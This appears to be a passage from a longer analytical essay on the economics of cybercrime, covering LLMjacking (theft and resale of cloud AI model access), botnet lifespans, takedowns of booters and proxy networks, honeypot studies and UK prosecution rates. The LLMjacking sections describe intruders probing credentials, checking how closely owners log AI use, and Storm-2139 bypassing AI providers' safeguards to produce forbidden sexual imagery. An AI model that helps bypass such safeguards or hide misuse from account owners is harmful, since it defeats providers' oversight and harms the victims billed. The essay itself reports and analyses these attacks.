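Brucato's *Stolen Cloud Credentials Used in New AI Attack* (2024), published by Sysdig on 6 May, was the first description of LLMjacking. In the attack it describes, intruders took cloud credentials from a server whose web software had a known flaw. They had a program that could test credentials for ten AI services, and they tried to use Anthropic's Claude language models. Sysdig also found traces of software that lets many people use a pool of AI accounts through a single address without seeing the keys, and concluded that the intruders meant to sell access.

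At first the intruders' program only checked which models each credential could reach and how much use the account's limits allowed, without asking the models any real questions. The earlier example of target knowledge was how many machines a given account may rent. Intruders could look up the equivalent for AI services after getting in, so not knowing it beforehand did not lead to a mistake. The tools also checked how closely the owner was recording AI use, so anyone who used them got some concealment knowledge with the software.

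Cloud companies made customers apply before using certain models, sometimes through a short form. Brucato calls this "more of a speed bump" than a real barrier. According to CyberInsider, Sysdig reported later in 2024 that thieves had begun switching on models the account's owner had never used. Their motives included personal use and getting round bans and sanctions. Someone who cannot lawfully buy access may value it at more than the official price.

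Brucato's best-known figure, a cost to the victim of more than $46,000 a day, is a calculation and not a bill. At the time an account could process up to 500,000 tokens per minute with Claude 2 in each region of Amazon's cloud. He took the average of the prices for tokens read and tokens written, which was 1.6 cents per thousand. That gives

500 × $0.016 = $8 per minute,

or $11,520 a day, and $46,080 if a thief used the full allowance in four regions around the clock. Sysdig later gave more than $100,000 a day for some attacks. The company sells tools to detect this kind of theft, and a worst case is good for business. The calculation is still useful because it shows how an account's limits determine the largest possible loss.

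In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in the Eastern District of Virginia, Security Affairs reports. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Members found customers' credentials in public sources, used them to get into AI services, bypassed the safeguards and resold the access, according to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*. They also gave buyers detailed instructions for producing forbidden material, including sexual images of celebrities.

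Microsoft divided those involved into three groups: creators, who made the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users. This resembles the malware trade, where the users need the least skill. The users in this case didn't even have to install anything on a victim's computer.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that the company amended its complaint in 2025 to name the main developers of the tools. It had identified four abroad and two in the United States, according to SC Media's *Microsoft continues cracks down on global generative AI cybercrime network*. Microsoft was the victim, but it also sold the services whose safeguards had failed, so it had reason to present the group as sophisticated and its own response as strong. Unlike an arrest, a lawsuit of this kind can expose people and disrupt what they use without putting anyone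 in custody.

### A market for access

By early 2026 the resale of stolen AI access had become a more open business. Cohen and Fogel describe a campaign they call Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which looked for exposed AI systems, tested what each could do and sold access to the ones that worked. Morin adds that buyers found the marketplace through Telegram and Discord and could pay with PayPal or cryptocurrency. Owners had connected many of the targeted systems to the internet without a password, so the operation could use them without stealing a key.

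Cohen and Fogel's description of the campaign as the first of its kind to become public is true only in a narrow sense, because Storm-2139 had been reselling access more than a year before. By the end of January, 60 percent of the traffic to their decoys came from a separate campaign against servers that connect AI models to a company's files and other programs, according to Techzine.

The operator was not careful. The control panel displayed the words "Hiii I'm Hecker", and the marketplace shared technical details with another website that had been publicly accused of DDoS attacks on its competitors. Researchers could therefore connect the business to a nickname and an earlier dispute. The nickname doesn't reveal who the operator is, however, and a seller who wants returning customers has some reason to keep the same nickname.

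A more recent case, which Shivam describes from a CrowdStrike report, shows how fast resale can use up an account. In May 2026 someone obtained a long-lasting access key belonging to a customer of a cloud service that offers AI models. The intruder could not use the models at first, but gained wider permissions and completed the steps the provider required for access. Almost 200,000 requests then went out in two minutes, about 1,700 per second, until the provider's rate limits slowed them down.

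The requests varied in length and went to several models and regions. CrowdStrike took this as a sign that many came from the intruder's own customers and that he was relaying them through the stolen account. If so, he was already selling access before he got this key, and the key gave him more to sell. The initial refusal, like the form Brucato describes, took some effort to get past but did not stop him.

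CrowdStrike published no final bill for the incident, and the number of requests isn't enough to calculate one. At the average Claude 2 price used earlier, 200,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each would have cost about $3,200. But many of the requests may well have failed. Together they would have used 200 million tokens in two minutes, 50 times what the limits in Brucato's example allowed across four regions, although limits have changed since 2024.

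Broader figures are harder to interpret. CrowdStrike says that cloud-related crime rose by 171 percent during a reporting period that ended in June 2026. The company sells protection against such crime, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a rise. Without the number of cases, the percentage could describe a rise from 7 to 19 or from 7,000 to 19,000. Better detection would also raise the figure. Recorded Future, which has a similar commercial interest, reports that attackers are also making more use of victims' AI services, both for profit and to help with the rest of an attack. The two companies' reports together make it more credible that such crime is growing, but they don't establish by how much.

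CrowdStrike also distinguishes LLMjacking from what it calls cost harvesting, in which an attacker generates AI usage just to run up the victim's bill. This attacker has already achieved that goal if the victim discovers the attack through the bill.

### Using a model without having it

An LLMjacker doesn't need hardware that can run a model, because the provider's data centre runs it. Large models don't fit on most hijacked PCs, but a thief with stolen access could use one from an old phone. In Brucato's worst case, the account could process two million tokens a minute, or about 33,000 per second. By the earlier estimate, a good graphics card running a far smaller model writes about 60 tokens per second for a single user, so the allowance equalled roughly 550 such cards. The comparison is rough because the allowance included tokens the model read, which take less time than tokens it writes,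 and because a card can serve several users at once.

A stolen key lets the thief use a model whose parameters stay on the provider's machines, so he can't copy them, train the model further or keep using it after the provider cancels the key. The provider can also filter his requests, which is why Storm-2139 needed tools to get round the safeguards. A hijacked PC, by contrast, goes on mining until its owner cleans it or someone cuts it off, and the hijacker decides what it runs. If a stolen cloud account includes virtual machines, the thief can install whatever he likes on them, including a model he has downloaded, but the cloud company can switch them off at any time.

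Stolen AI access may also be worth more to the thief than the same amount of computing stolen for mining. Parks mined about 27 cents of cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing he stole. An LLMjacker who uses a model for his own work gets its full benefit, and one who resells access can charge up to what his customers would otherwise pay, or more if they could not buy it legally. But unlike a miner, a reseller has to find buyers, keep them satisfied and collect their money, all of which require knowledge of the market and make him easier to track down.

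Providers can cancel a key immediately, so resellers pool many of them. If one account in the pool stops working, a buyer may hardly notice as long as the others can take over its requests. The reseller can then treat lost accounts as an ordinary business expense, if he can find new keys as fast as providers and their customers cancel the old ones.

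## How often were operations dismantled?

A cloud company can cancel a stolen key at once, but no single company can switch off a botnet. Someone has to notice it, and defenders then have to find a way to cut the operator off from the infected machines. Police may also look for the operator, but that is largely separate work. News reports tend to call any of these steps "dismantling" a botnet, even if the operator is free and has it running again a month later. It helps to distinguish between noticing an operation, disrupting it, arresting an operator, and ending the operation for good.

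Years can pass between a botnet's discovery and its disruption. Researchers first observed Sality in 2003, according to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), and Europol had been helping to remove parts of its infrastructure since 2017, as The Brussels Times reports. Defenders knew about Sality for 23 years before they cut its operator off. Kimwolf, which was much harder to overlook, began in October 2025. In late November, researchers observed 1.7 billion attack commands within three days, according to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025). Authorities disrupted it less than four months later.

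A botnet can stop running before or after its operators are arrested. Mirai's creators abandoned the original botnet, which nobody had taken down, and later pleaded guilty. Kimwolf was running again in the same month that police arrested its alleged operator.

A successful disruption can leave malware running. Sality's operator can no longer send orders to infected machines, but CrowdStrike warns that malware already on them stays active until someone removes it. His main program replaced payment addresses with his own, so it may still be diverting victims' payments to him.

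### Fifteen large operations

The table below covers 15 well-known operations. The first date is that of the earliest reported activity, which investigators often worked out afterwards. The second is the date of the first large action that cut the operators off from machines or servers, even if they soon recovered.

Some of the starting dates are rough. Symantec told the Associated Press (2015) only that Ramnit, a botnet that stole banking details, had run for at least five years. Tom's Hardware reports that SocksEscort, which relayed traffic through infected routers, ran for 16 years, and Krebs on Security (2026) reported in June that Popa, a botnet of TV boxes, was four years old. Glassworm, which targeted programmers, had been active since early 2025, according to TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware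 Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) gives the starting date for Gootloader, which helped ransomware gangs get into victims' computers.

Emotet and TrickBot both began as programs for stealing bank logins and later installed other criminals' malware. 911 S5 sold access to the internet connections of people who had installed its free VPN programs. The dates for Emotet, TrickBot, 911 S5 and Conficker, and for Ramnit's return, are the commonly reported ones. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) confirms when authorities in eight countries took control of Emotet's infrastructure.

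| Operation | First activity | First disruption | Years between | Arrest or conviction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | November 2008 | February 2009 | 0.2 | None of its authors | Yes, in a new version within weeks |
| Mariposa | December 2008 | December 2009 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes, for a few weeks |
| Ramnit | 2010 or earlier | February 2015 | At least 5 | None known | Yes, by the end of 2015 |
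| Mirai (original) | Summer 2016 | None | – | Yes | Copies continued |
| TrickBot | 2016 | October 2020 | 4 | Yes | Yes, within weeks |
| Emotet | 2014 | January 2021 | 6.5 | Yes, reportedly two people | Yes, in November 2021 |
| 911 S5 | 2014 | May 2024 | 10 | Yes | None known |
| SocksEscort | About 2010 | March 2026 | 16 | None known | None known |
| Aisuru | Late 2024 | March 2026 | 1.3 | Unclear | None known |
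| Kimwolf | October 2025 | March 2026 | 0.4 | Yes, one suspect | Yes, by May 2026 |
| Glassworm | Early 2025 | May 2026 | 1.3 | None known | None known |
| Popa (NetNut) | 2022 | July 2026 | 4 | None known | None known |
| Sality | 2003 | August 2026 | 23 | None known | None known |
| XCPE | Unknown | About November 2026 | Unknown | None known | Too recent |
| Gootloader | 2018 | November 2026 | 8.5 | None known | Too recent |

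Thirteen of these operations have both dates, and the median time between them is four years. The median is sensitive to which operations are included. None falls between 1.3 and four years, so four more short-lived botnets would lower it to 1.3 years.

At least six of the 15 operations led to the arrest or conviction of someone accused of helping to run them. Only one of the eight operations that defenders first disrupted in 2026, Kimwolf, has led to a known arrest, compared with five of the seven older cases. More arrests may follow, since investigators need time and seized servers can contain evidence. The two men in the cloud cases described earlier stayed free for between two and a little over three years after starting their schemes.

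All five operations that defenders first disrupted before 2022 came back in some form. 911 S5 apparently has not, and police arrested its alleged administrator in the same month that they seized its servers. But arrests do not always end an operation. Police also arrested people connected with Emotet and TrickBot, and both operations continued, probably because each belonged to a larger group that could replace the people it lost.

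### From a median to a yearly chance

We can turn the median into a yearly chance of disruption if we assume that the chance is the same for every operation and in every year of its life. Call that chance *p*. An operation gets through *m* years undisturbed with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. At the median this equals one half, so

*p* = 1 − 2^(−1/*m*).

With a median of four years, *p* is about 16 percent, so 84 percent of operations would survive one year and 18 percent would survive ten. This median corresponds to a risk of about 0.33 percent per week, a sixth of the 2 percent weekly risk of disaster in the invented example near the beginning.

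The data fit a constant rate of disruption only roughly. At a constant rate, defenders would have disrupted about three of the 13 operations within 18 months, and about one would have lasted 16 years. The actual numbers were five and two. With so few cases the difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if some botnets are easy to disrupt and others hard. In that case, a botnet that has already lasted ten years is probably one of the hard ones, and its risk of disruption in the following year is lower than 16 percent.

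For botnets in general, 16 percent a year is probably too high, because the calculation includes only operations that defenders disrupted. Those 13 operations ran for about 81 years in total. Nobody knows how many others stopped without any outside action, but if there were another 13 that each ran for five years, the rate would fall to 13 disruptions in 146 years, or about 9 percent a year.

### Why did Conficker and Sality last?

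Conficker's bots, like Torpig's, used the date to calculate which domain names to check for orders. From February 2009 a group of companies and researchers registered or blocked these names in advance. The operators responded with a new version that used far more names each day and let infected machines pass orders to one another. Because the operators needed only one working name, the defenders now had to block every name, every day, in many countries.

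Conficker also spread by itself, and many owners never cleaned or updated their PCs, so large numbers of machines stayed infected for years. The operators made little use of them after the spring of 2009. Perhaps the defenders' blocking worked, or perhaps the operators decided that a botnet watched by so many people was too dangerous to use. Judging by the number of infected machines would therefore make the operation seem to have lasted much longer than it did.

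The Sality operation also lasted, which CrowdStrike attributes partly to the lack of a central server and partly to the way the malware spread. Sality copied itself into other programs, which carried it to new machines through shared folders, removable drives and file sharing, so the operator didn't have to keep infecting people. A booter needs more upkeep because its staff have to keep moving servers.

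Low costs presumably helped as well. Sality's operator stole only $150,000 in cryptocurrency over eight years, but he left much of it unspent while prices rose. CrowdStrike estimates that the coins were worth about 147 million rubles (roughly $1.35 million) at their peak in January 2025, which one person with few expenses could live on for a long time.

Researchers eventually isolated Sality's bots from the operator by adding their own machines to the bots' lists of peers and removing the genuine entries. They could add their machines because a bot could not reliably tell an infected machine from one that a defender had set up to behave like it. The researchers could not directly reach most of the infected computers, which were behind firewalls, so they waited for those computers to make contact. The operator couldn't fix the weakness with an update, because a new version would have had to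 compete with the old one for the same files.

A CrowdStrike researcher told Reuters that the Sality takeover was the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever carried out, according to The Record. Understanding the malware from its code took a lot of work, but defenders had already used the same general method against the GameOver Zeus botnet in 2014 and the Kelihos botnet in 2017. That suggests Sality survived its last decade partly because nobody had put enough effort into stopping it. It was shrinking, and the thefts CrowdStrike could count were small by the standards of organised crime.

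### Proxy networks and TV boxes

An operator who sells access to infected machines can stay in business after losing them. In July 2026 the FBI and Google disrupted NetNut, a large residential proxy service. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that its network, also known as the Popa botnet, had more than two million devices. Many were cheap TV boxes with software that let strangers use the owner's internet connection.

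Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq, owns NetNut. Alarum had marketed its software as a way for people to share their internet connections voluntarily, but independent reviewers found that the apps containing it did not clearly ask users for permission. After the seizures, the company said it would help law enforcement investigate any misuse of its infrastructure. If the researchers who linked the company to Popa are right, it ran a growing botnet for four years while publishing accounts for its shareholders.

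The FBI's notice appeared on one of NetNut's domain names, but NetNut's main sales website stayed online for a time under another. Some commentators thought the FBI had seized the wrong domain. According to Poireault, other security experts replied that both belonged to the same operation and that the important servers, which controlled the devices, were already gone.

A sales website that survives a takedown can be valuable even without a botnet. According to SecurityWeek (2026), Google has observed that proxy operators who lose machines start buying capacity from competitors and reselling it. Their customers may hardly notice the change. Google's claim that it reduced NetNut's supply by millions of devices could therefore be accurate even if many customers kept using other people's machines through a different supplier.

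One of those suppliers was XCPE, a botnet hidden inside more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Google announced an action against it on 2 November 2026. Google attributes the botnet with high confidence to Videostrong Technology, a Chinese company that made many of the boxes, according to *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Help Net Security, 2026). It says that Videostrong sold criminals access to customers' devices and installed their programs, including NetNut's.

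Such an operator doesn't need to know how to break into devices, because victims buy them already infected and plug them in. The operator does need a factory, or influence over one, and needs to know how Google tests devices, since the boxes passed those tests. The malware is hard for owners to remove. Help Net Security reports that its main component reinstalls itself after a restart.

Google has not said when XCPE started, but it says the malware shipped in many models for years, according to Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026). If XCPE ran for more than four years, including it would raise the table's median to between four and five years.

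Google estimates that the action also cut criminals off from at least ten million other devices by shutting down command servers that Videostrong's customers used elsewhere. Ben Brundage of Synthient told Krebs that the figure of 1.3 million was highly conservative. Both companies took part in the takedown, so they have some reason to describe it as large.

Google also banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices and tightened its tests. These measures should reduce the supply of newly infected boxes, whereas most takedowns only deal with machines already infected. Google warns that individual takedowns will not solve the problem, because proxy companies, advertising fraudsters and the people who supply them with machines quickly find new partners.

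The Dutch takedown in June 2026, in which police seized servers, targeted a botnet of 17 million devices connected to Asocks, another proxy service. BGR's *Huge Botnet Linked To Russia Infected Over 10 Million Devices* reports that a security company had found a botnet of about 190,000 devices feeding the same service in 2024, about two years before the takedown. The two may have been separate botnets, so we can't treat the figures as a measure of growth.

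### What do takedowns achieve?

The best measurements are of booters, because these websites have to be visible to their customers and many publish how many attacks they carry out. *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, compared the number of DDoS attacks before and after police actions, court cases and other events.

The researchers had two sources of data. Since 2014, decoy computers had recorded a common type of attack in which the attacker bounces traffic off badly configured machines. Every week since November 2017, the researchers had also collected booters' own running totals of attacks, covering at least three-quarters of active booters. Booters may exaggerate to attract customers, and the researchers excluded one whose weekly totals were suspiciously often multiples of 1,000. But the two sources showed large drops at the same times, so the booters are unlikely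 to have invented most of their figures.

The researchers fitted a negative binomial regression, a statistical model for counts that vary a lot from week to week. They used it to estimate how many attacks to expect given the trend and the season, so they could tell whether the number after an event such as a court case or takedown was unusually low. Court cases had no consistent effect. Takedowns of single booters were followed by significant but short reductions in attacks.

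Wider disruptions reduced attacks for longer. In October 2016 HackForums, the site where Mirai's code had appeared, closed the section where booters advertised. Attacks around the world fell for 13 weeks, although nobody had seized any servers. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domain names and announced three arrests, and attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks.

In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the same FBI operation using entirely different data, five months of traffic from an internet exchange (where many networks connect) and two internet providers. They too found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon continued under a new name.

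The police tried again on a larger scale four years later. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domain names of 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters to warn customers and make them distrust the real ones. In May 2023 the authorities seized 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized in December.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked what happened after the seizures. Some of the researchers had worked with the police, who redirected visitors from the seized websites to a page the team hosted. The team also watched booters' chat channels for new addresses and used four sets of attack records covering two years.

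| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from buying a new domain name to returning | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on worldwide attacks | 20 to 40% fewer | Minimal |

Every booter targeted in the second wave came back, but most of them had already returned after an earlier seizure, while 23 others had given up in December. Operators who survive one takedown are likely to be more determined or better prepared than average, so the two percentages don't show that seizures had become less effective. But the shorter time to set up a new address suggests that operators had learned from experience. They had also moved some of their domain registrations out of reach, as the share of seized domain names registered in the United States fell from 88 to 69 percent.

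The booters found it easier to return than to win back customers. Traffic to their new addresses was 80 to 90 percent lower than before, even though most of the addresses closely resembled the old ones. A booter's reputation depends partly on its name and its place in search results. The takedown also hurt smaller booters that had not attracted police attention, because they bought attack capacity from some of the seized ones. Requests from these smaller booters fell by about 80 percent within a week.

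The total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. A 30 percent drop lasting six weeks reduces a full year's attacks by about 3.5 percent. By the same calculation, the 2018 operation prevented a little over 6 percent of a year's attacks. These are small gains for months of work by several police forces, though Vu and colleagues also found that customers felt less safe and that some operators left the market for good.

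None of these studies had a control group, so something else that changed in the same weeks could explain the drops in attacks. But the researchers adjusted for trends, and independent sources show attacks falling at the same times, so chance is a poor explanation for the larger effects.

Some botnets take much longer than a day to recover. Emotet took about ten months to return. Police had mostly taken the booters' domain names, so the operators could point new names at any servers they still had. Someone whose infected machines no longer receive orders has a harder job, and may have to start infecting machines all over again. But someone who uses stolen machines only for himself would avoid the damage that hurt booters most, which was the loss of customers.

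Operators who return after a seizure give police another chance to identify them. Polish authorities arrested four administrators of DDoS-for-hire services, several of whom had run websites that American authorities had seized before, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*. Even so, the department acknowledged in April 2026, in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, that such services had continued to proliferate.

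### Operation Endgame

Since 2024 police have tried to counter quick recoveries with repeated operations. Operation Endgame is an international campaign against the malware and services that let criminals, especially ransomware gangs, get into computers. Its first round, in May 2024, targeted several programs, including SmokeLoader and TrickBot, that install other malware, according to Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024). Microsoft and the American military had disrupted TrickBot in October 2020, but police still considered it worth targeting more than three years later.

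In May 2025 authorities took down over 300 servers, seized more than 3 million euros in cryptocurrency and obtained international arrest warrants for 20 people, as Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports. A suspect can ignore a warrant for years if the country where he lives doesn't enforce it. A further round in November 2025 hit three services that had infected hundreds of thousands of computers, according to Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025). Another in June 2026 targeted malware that its makers rented to other criminals, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

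In November 2026, police in nine countries acted against Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC. They took 235 servers and 257 domain names and recovered more than six million stolen logins, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*. StealC, which copies passwords from infected computers, lost 102 servers. Police had first acted against it in June without shutting it down. They may have missed some of these servers then, or the operators may have set up new ones.

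Whether repeated takedowns work depends on how quickly an operator recovers. An operator who loses everything every six months and needs one month to rebuild is out of action for a sixth of the time, while one who needs ten months, as Emotet did, would never get back to work. But the rounds of Endgame have mostly hit different targets, so few operators have faced a takedown every six months. Police also can't recover passwords that criminals have already sold. The six million logins included access to many kinds of services, and anyone who bought copies can use them until the victims change their passwords.

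### Operations missing from the table

We cannot work out what share of all operations were taken down from a list of famous takedowns, because we don't know how many botnets went unnoticed. Booters are an exception because they advertise, which makes them possible to count. In December 2022 the FBI seized about half of the booters then operating, but it chose the largest, so the risk to a small one must have been much lower.

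A smaller botnet could also draw attention through the harm it did. Gootloader infected at least 25,000 computers in eight years, fewer than Mirai took over in its first day. The U.S. Department of Justice linked Gootloader to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, with losses of about $28.8 million, and an official said its targets included the American military. Police have good reason to pursue a botnet like that before one of the same size that only mines cryptocurrency. The 15 operations in the table mostly attacked websites, stole money or sold access to people who did, so quieter ones may tend to last longer than the median. When they stop, outsiders often won't know why.

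Some operators also live where foreign police can't reach them. TechCentral.ie describes Sality as based in Russia. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sality's operator used the botnet to attack a Ukrainian forum discussing the fighting around Kharkiv. CrowdStrike thinks his motive was probably patriotic, but the attack doesn't prove that the Russian state protected him or even knew who he was. Even so, Russia does not extradite its citizens, so identifying him might not have been enough to stop him.

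Governments also run botnets, or pay companies that do. American officials have attributed Raptor Train and KV, two botnets on TechCentral.ie's list of earlier takedowns, to hackers working for China. Foreign police can seize a state-backed botnet's servers, but the state behind it is very unlikely to arrest the people running it.

American prosecutors can often do no more than publish charges against criminals in such countries. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced the indictment of the alleged leader of Qakbot, another botnet used by ransomware gangs, while he was apparently still in Russia. These criminals can still be arrested when they travel abroad. Police arrested one of TrickBot's Russian programmers in South Korea in 2021, and he later pleaded guilty in an American court.

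## What did mistakes cost the operators?

Most mistakes by intruders waste a single attempt. When a program guesses a wrong password, the login fails and the program tries again somewhere else. Arrest is far more serious but much rarer, and a wrong guess seldom leads to it.

### Failed attempts

Honeypots are a good source on failure because these decoys record every attempt to get in. *Fifteen Months in the Life of a Honeyfarm* (Munteanu, Saidi and colleagues, 2023) studied 221 of them in 55 countries. On a typical day they received about 1.6 million connections in total, or around 7,200 each. Even the least visited one received more than 360,000 over the 15 months, about one every two minutes.

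The share of login attempts that succeed depends on how easy the researchers make it to get in. These decoys accepted almost any password for one account, so we can't learn a realistic success rate from them. *HoneyWin* (2025) describes a closer imitation of a company's network, with three Windows computers behind a gateway. In 34 days, intruders made 1.24 million login attempts, of which 359 (about 0.03 percent) worked. *Lessons Learned from the deployment of a high-interaction honeypot* (2007) reports that 344 of 248,717 attempts (about 0.14 percent) worked over 131 days on a decoy with 17 bait accounts. The researchers set up different accounts and passwords in the two studies, so the rates don't show a trend.

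Barron and Nikiforakis (2017), in *Picky Attackers*, varied how hard it was to break into their 42 decoys. At first the decoys let anyone in by the third password guess, and recorded 210,848 logins in 41 days. Then the researchers gave each decoy one fixed password from a list of about a thousand popular ones, and logins fell to 1,383 over the next 43 days. They calculated that only 6.25 percent of attackers were persistent enough to guess a fairly common password. They suggest that most attackers would rather move on because the internet has so many other insecure machines.

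Many intruders who got in didn't realize they were on a decoy. In about two-thirds of the logins in the easy round, they tried to relay traffic through the decoy, which logged the requests but forwarded nothing. They kept sending requests anyway, including more than 11 million to just four destinations. Only about 17 percent of the automated intruders examined the machine, compared with around two-thirds of the people who typed commands themselves. A quick look might not have exposed the decoys, since they imitated a badly maintained computer when they couldn't do what an intruder asked.

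Some apparent mistakes may be gaps in the records. *Attacks Come to Those Who Wait* (Munteanu, Suriyanarayanan and colleagues, 2025) covers the same 221 decoys up to August 2024. In about 15 million sessions the intruder tried to run a file, but in about 12 million of those the decoy had no trace of it. Either the intruders' programs were misconfigured, or the intruders had copied the files over by a method the decoys couldn't record.

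A decoy could even be useful to an intruder who mistook it for a real machine. Between January and April 2024, someone using four internet addresses logged in to 180 of the decoys and had them send about 20 million requests to other websites, most of them Russian or Ukrainian. The decoys carried out the requests because they could fetch web pages, a feature that lets researchers collect copies of the malware that intruders download.

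Failure seems to have had few consequences. In the 2023 study, more than 100 addresses each contacted the decoys on over 90 percent of the days. Evidently nobody had stopped them, though some may have belonged to researchers who scan the internet for legitimate reasons. About half of the addresses that ran commands on a decoy had also failed to log in at other times. Munteanu and colleagues expected this, because attackers try passwords from machines they have already taken over. Security companies use honeypot data to block suspicious addresses, but this blocks a hijacked machine, which the operator can replace.

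The failures predicted for an ignorant operator did happen, hundreds of millions of times, and researchers saw them. But the researchers were studying behaviour rather than looking for culprits, and Barron and Nikiforakis did not try to find out who the intruders were.

### Lost machines and lost operations

Losing a machine matters little as long as new ones keep coming. Suppose an operator infects 300 machines a week and loses 3 percent of what he has. The botnet settles at 10,000 machines, where 3 percent is also 300. In general it settles at

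machines = weekly infections ÷ weekly share lost.

If the operator loses 1,000 machines through a mistake, he has lost the equivalent of a little over three weeks of new infections, and the botnet slowly grows back towards 10,000. At the pay-per-install prices of 2010 and 2011, he could also have bought 1,000 American replacements for at most $180.

Losing the supply of new machines is worse. If a rival infects half of the vulnerable machines before the operator reaches them, the botnet shrinks towards 5,000. If manufacturers fix the weakness and the operator finds no other, he gains no new machines but still loses 3 percent of the botnet a week, which halves it in about 23 weeks. Kimwolf's growth slowed sharply after proxy companies fixed their weakness, but many devices infected by Mirai had no built-in way to receive a fix.

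A rival can also go after machines an operator already controls. In January 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported that the people behind Kimwolf had boasted by sharing a screenshot that seemed to show them inside the control panel of Badbox 2.0, a Chinese botnet of TV boxes sold with malware already installed. If the screenshot was genuine, Badbox 2.0's operators had failed to protect the system that controlled every box. The screenshot also contained clues to the identities of those operators, whom the FBI and Google were looking for.

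When operators lose a whole operation through a mistake, the mistake usually involves something all the machines depend on. Torpig's operators left domain names unregistered, and Sality's bots accepted defenders' machines as fellow bots. Sality's operator kept control of the botnet for 23 years despite that flaw.

All the machines in a mining operation may earn for one wallet, so a pool that bans the wallet stops payment for all of them at once. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that only some operators updated their software after a ban. Forum users recommended pools that seldom banned anyone, so for someone who knew the market, a ban could be just a temporary interruption. Operators who lose everything but remain free can often start again. Many of the seized booters soon returned, and Netkairo recovered the Mariposa botnet with a bribe.

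### How many offences lead to court?

In 2019 the United Kingdom had 17,600 reported hacking offences and 57 prosecutions under the Computer Misuse Act, its main law against hacking, or one prosecution for every 309 reports. The figures come from the law firm RPC, cited in ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019*. RPC said the police lacked resources and concentrated on large attacks that threatened national security, leaving smaller cases unsolved.

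The article treats prosecutions and convictions as the same thing, but the difference is small. The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) reported that nearly 90 percent of the previous year's hacking prosecutions ended in conviction, and it put the chance of prison at 16 percent. If those rates also held in 2019, the 57 prosecutions led to about 51 convictions and eight prison sentences. The Register counted only 422 prosecutions under the Act in a decade.

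Victims report only about one in 14 computer misuse offences to the police or to Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, according to an estimate from the Crime Survey for England and Wales that Turner cites in *ONS*. The survey asks people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they reported them. Some victims don't bother to report an offence, while others never notice it. Someone whose computer has slowed down may blame its age rather than a hidden miner, and so wouldn't mention it in a survey either.

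If that ratio applied in 2019, there was about one prosecution for every 4,300 offences. Even this may overstate the risk of prosecution, because the survey's own estimate was roughly 745,000 incidents in the year to March 2023, or about 13,000 for each of the 57 prosecutions. But the years don't match, and the survey's estimate changes a lot. It fell from 1.8 million in the year to March 2017, then more recently rose by 37 percent. Prosecutions are very rare compared with offences, but we can't put the rate much more precisely than one in several thousand.

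Prosecutions are also hard to count. Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025) records that in December 2025 a member of parliament asked how many cybercriminals the courts had prosecuted and convicted in each year from 2022 to 2024. The minister gave no totals, explaining that the law defines no offence as "cyber crime". He referred to the general court statistics and added that some offences in the Computer Misuse Act could count. Counting only prosecutions under a hacking law would miss people who steal computing but face other charges, as Parks did in the United States when he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Investigations also take years, so many people prosecuted in 2019 must have committed their offences before then.

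Figures per offence are also a poor measure of the risk to one person. Police accuse the Mykolaiv man of breaking into 1,500 accounts, which would be 1,500 offences but could lead to a single trial. Some of the people responsible for British offences live in countries that won't extradite them, so a British resident who did the same things would probably run a greater risk than the average.

### What exposed the people who were caught?

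The next table compares the known mistakes in seven of the cases described earlier. It separates errors an operator might have made from ignorance, errors he made although he knew better, and whatever drew investigators' attention to him. Several entries are allegations or informed guesses, because court documents seldom explain what a suspect didn't know.

| Who | Possible ignorance | Knew better | Drew attention |
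|---|---|---|---|
| Netkairo (Mariposa) | Kept open records and paid in his own name | Connected from home without his VPN | Unusual traffic, then an attack on an investigator |
| Jha and White (Mirai) | No clear sign | Jha shared his exploits with associates | Attacked a journalist; Jha taunted his university |
| Kaye (copy of Mirai) | Apparently didn't foresee the outage | Left clues online | Cut off almost a million households |
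| Ottawa suspect (Kimwolf) | No clear sign | Allegedly hid his address only some of the time | Allegedly attacked a journalist and a researcher |
| Parks (cloud fraud) | May not have realised that repeated $9,999 transfers look suspicious | Used a VPN but registered accounts through his own companies | Left bills of $3.5 million unpaid |
| Mykolaiv suspect (cloud accounts) | Unknown | Unknown | Allegedly took over 1,500 accounts at one company |
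| SmokeLoader customers | May not have known that the seller's records could identify them | Unknown | None known; police found them through the seller |

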